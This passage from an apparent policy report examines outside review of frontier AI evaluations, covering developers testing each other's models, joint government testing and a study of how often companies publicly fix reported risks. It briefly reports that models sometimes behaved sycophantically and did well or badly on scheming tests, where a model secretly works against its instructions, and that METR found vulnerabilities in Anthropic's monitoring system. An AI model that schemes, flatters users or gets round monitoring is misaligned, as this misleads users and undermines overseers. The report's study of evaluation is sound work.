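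This is better evidence that reviewers can correct a developer's interpretation of results than that they can improve a test. A reviewer who had seen only the evaluation protocol before approving it could not have known how the company would later describe the results.

METR's three weeks inside Anthropic provide more direct evidence that outsiders can find technical faults. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR attacked the company's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic's staff knew the system better and had good reason to want it to work, so this is good evidence that insiders have blind spots. The finding concerns a safeguard, though, and may not apply to test design, where insiders could have different blind spots.

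METR and Redwood Research had inside access at OpenAI when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There were so many records that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe both projects as limited, and recommend continuous assessments so that evaluators can check whether a correction still works after the company changes its systems.

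### When developers test each other

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models. Rival developers have an advantage over most outside evaluators because they employ people who build similar systems and do not rely on income from the company they are testing. But each developer may hesitate to criticise a company that is about to report on it in return.

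PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that, on Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behaviour, especially when users asked for help with misuse. Models from both companies were sometimes sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at following the right instruction when several conflicted, but less good at resisting jailbreaks.

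The most useful result for protocol design came from OpenAI's tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its instructions. The Claude 4 models did especially well or especially badly depending on the subset of tests. A developer that ran only one subset could have honestly reported either conclusion, depending on which subset it ran. A second team that runs its own tests can reveal this kind of dependence, while an exact rerun of one test would not.

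By agreement, each company relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, so the results apply more to the models than to the products customers used. Each company otherwise used its own tests, and neither had to approve the other's.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models after those models were public, too late to affect their release. Both companies said their next models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had improved. The findings may have contributed to those improvements, or the companies may have been making them anyway.

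### When governments test together

Government institutes that run the same test jointly can check whether their shared protocol is clear enough for different teams to get the same result, which a single evaluator cannot do. If two institutes test the same version of a model and one reports 40% while the other reports 60%, they can compare prompts, settings and scoring until they find the cause. They can then specify in the next protocol how to handle that part of the test.

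The International Network wrote its guide partly to settle such choices. UK AISI reports that members also discussed difficulties in testing agents when they met in Seoul. Even these specialised institutes still need to agree on basic settings, which suggests that evaluators can easily leave gaps in a protocol without noticing.

Agreement between institutes would not prove that a test was valid. For example, three institutes that used SWE-bench Pro with identical settings would all have rejected the same correct repairs. Joint testing is best at finding ambiguous instructions, while audits are better at finding faults that every team shares.

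### How often companies publicly respond

The broadest evidence on what companies do with outsiders' findings comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected evaluations by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and looked for public evidence that companies or policymakers had responded to them.

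| Step | Number | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 449 | Evaluations of frontier AI published between March 2023 and August 2026 |
| Findings | 1,120 | Distinct findings about frontier models |
| Adverse findings | 211 | Empirical evidence of a credible safety hazard, as developers' own safety frameworks describe it, in an identifiable model or developer |
| Significant risks | 179 | Findings that met criteria the researchers had defined in advance |
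| No adequate public response | 154 | Significant risks for which no company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response |

The researchers found an adequate public response to 25 of the 179 significant risks, or 14.0%. Using the developers' own frameworks to decide what counts as a hazard was sensible, because a company cannot easily dismiss a danger it has promised to manage.

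To count as a response, the company's action had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly. Suppose an institute publishes a jailbreak that gets a model to give instructions for making a toxin. Under this definition:

- If the company blocks the method and credits the institute's finding in its system card, the response counts.
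- If the company blocks the method without telling anyone, it does not count.
- If the company announces stronger safeguards but does not connect them to the finding, it does not count.
- If the company replies that it takes safety seriously, it does not count, because this is not a specific mitigation.

The main limitation is that the data omit private and unattributed fixes. Companies have ordinary reasons to keep quiet about a fix: describing it could help attackers, and crediting an outsider could look like an admission of fault. For a majority of the 179 findings to have had an adequate response, companies would have had to make at least 65 such fixes among the 154 remaining cases (about 42%). Nobody outside the companies can rule that out.

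The sample may also leave out some of the most effective reviews. If an outsider privately reports a fault before release and the developer fixes it, the outsider may never publish the finding. The 449 reports would then over-represent problems that developers had not already fixed.

In other cases, a company may be justified in not responding because it has good evidence that the finding is wrong or that an existing safeguard already covers it. Findings from evaluators who had little time or access are also easier to dismiss. When the study appeared, companies had had only about three months to respond to a finding from August 2026.

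The 14.0% figure could also overstate outsiders' influence, because a company might credit an outsider for a change it had already planned. The 25 responses are close to a minimum for how often companies acted, but they don't establish how often the evaluation was the reason.

The researchers also had to judge what was "proportionate", and others might judge differently. Casper has a known position on the subject, since he also co-wrote both papers led by Charnock that argue for deeper outside access. Because the study relies on public documents, critics can check its judgements.

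There is even less public record of policymakers responding to findings. The Belfer Center researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, had documented uptake in policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action. This fits the laws now in force, most of which do not require anyone to act on an evaluator's finding.

The study supports the limited conclusion that the public can rarely confirm that a developer fixed a serious problem an outsider reported. Even if companies quietly fix many such problems, customers, regulators and other developers cannot tell which ones have been fixed.

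### Changes that companies did document

OpenAI publicly described AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 and the safeguard updates that followed. This appears to be the kind of specific, attributed response that the Belfer Center researchers looked for. But AISI could not verify the final safeguards, so a public response does not prove that the repair worked. An evaluator needs to check for both a public response and a successful repair.

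Other real changes would not fit the definition. OpenAI changed its gpt-oss protocol in response to comments on a method, so there was no dangerous model behaviour to mitigate. Anthropic's announcement about its research threshold changed the company's assessment of risk but did not add a safeguard.

These cases show that developers sometimes act on what outsiders tell them. There are too few cases to estimate how often this happens, and they are likely to be the ones that companies were happy to publicise.

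Better records would help answer that question. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a company document what it did about a finding and why, and send this record to both the evaluator and the body that oversees evaluators. The evaluator would then retest the system and check whether the repair had caused new faults. A company that decided to do nothing would have to give its reasons, so overseers could tell a considered decision not to act from neglect.

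That proposal gives the full findings to the company and the overseer, but not necessarily to the public. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose making more of the process public. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months and list the recommendations the company had not yet addressed. The company would name a senior employee responsible for its response, publish which recommendations it intended to adopt, and report on its progress.

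Either arrangement would make unattributed fixes easier to count. Some details of security flaws would have to stay confidential, but a company could usually confirm that it had fixed one without explaining how to exploit it.

### The comparison that is missing

A direct test of sign-off would compare protocols that an outsider approved in advance with similar protocols that lacked such approval. The audits, METR's reviews and the Belfer Center study do not make this comparison, so we cannot use them to estimate how many errors prior approval prevents or to tell whether joint approval works better than a developer's own careful review.

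Research on related kinds of oversight has the same gap. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) observe that most existing ways of evaluating AI systems lack evidence that they work. They designed a procedure in which outsiders interview the people responsible for a system, rate its development against good practice and recommend improvements. They then tried it on two systems, one that labels business documents and one that helps a public agency allocate housing, and interviewed six experts.

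The procedure identified problems specific to each system, which is encouraging. But neither system was a frontier model, and there was no comparison group that went without the procedure. Kim and colleagues assume that a better process causes better outcomes, and say that testing this rigorously would require following systems over time in several fields.

Without a direct comparison, the case for sign-off depends on which kinds of error an approver could plausibly catch. A competent outsider with enough time should notice if a written plan has no rule on cheating, an unreasonably small token budget or a vague threshold. Contamination is much harder to see in advance. The faults in SWE-bench Verified fall in between. A reviewer could have found the missing function name by comparing the description with the tests, but that task got through review by three engineers.

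The Gujarat pollution audits provide some of the missing evidence on auditors' incentives, and the heart trials provide some on fixing outcomes in advance. Neither can replace measuring how well an outsider would judge a test that the model may recognise as a test.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and classifies 68% of them as internal. In these evaluations, about 350 in total, the developer tested its own model and could have asked an outsider to sign off on the protocol first.
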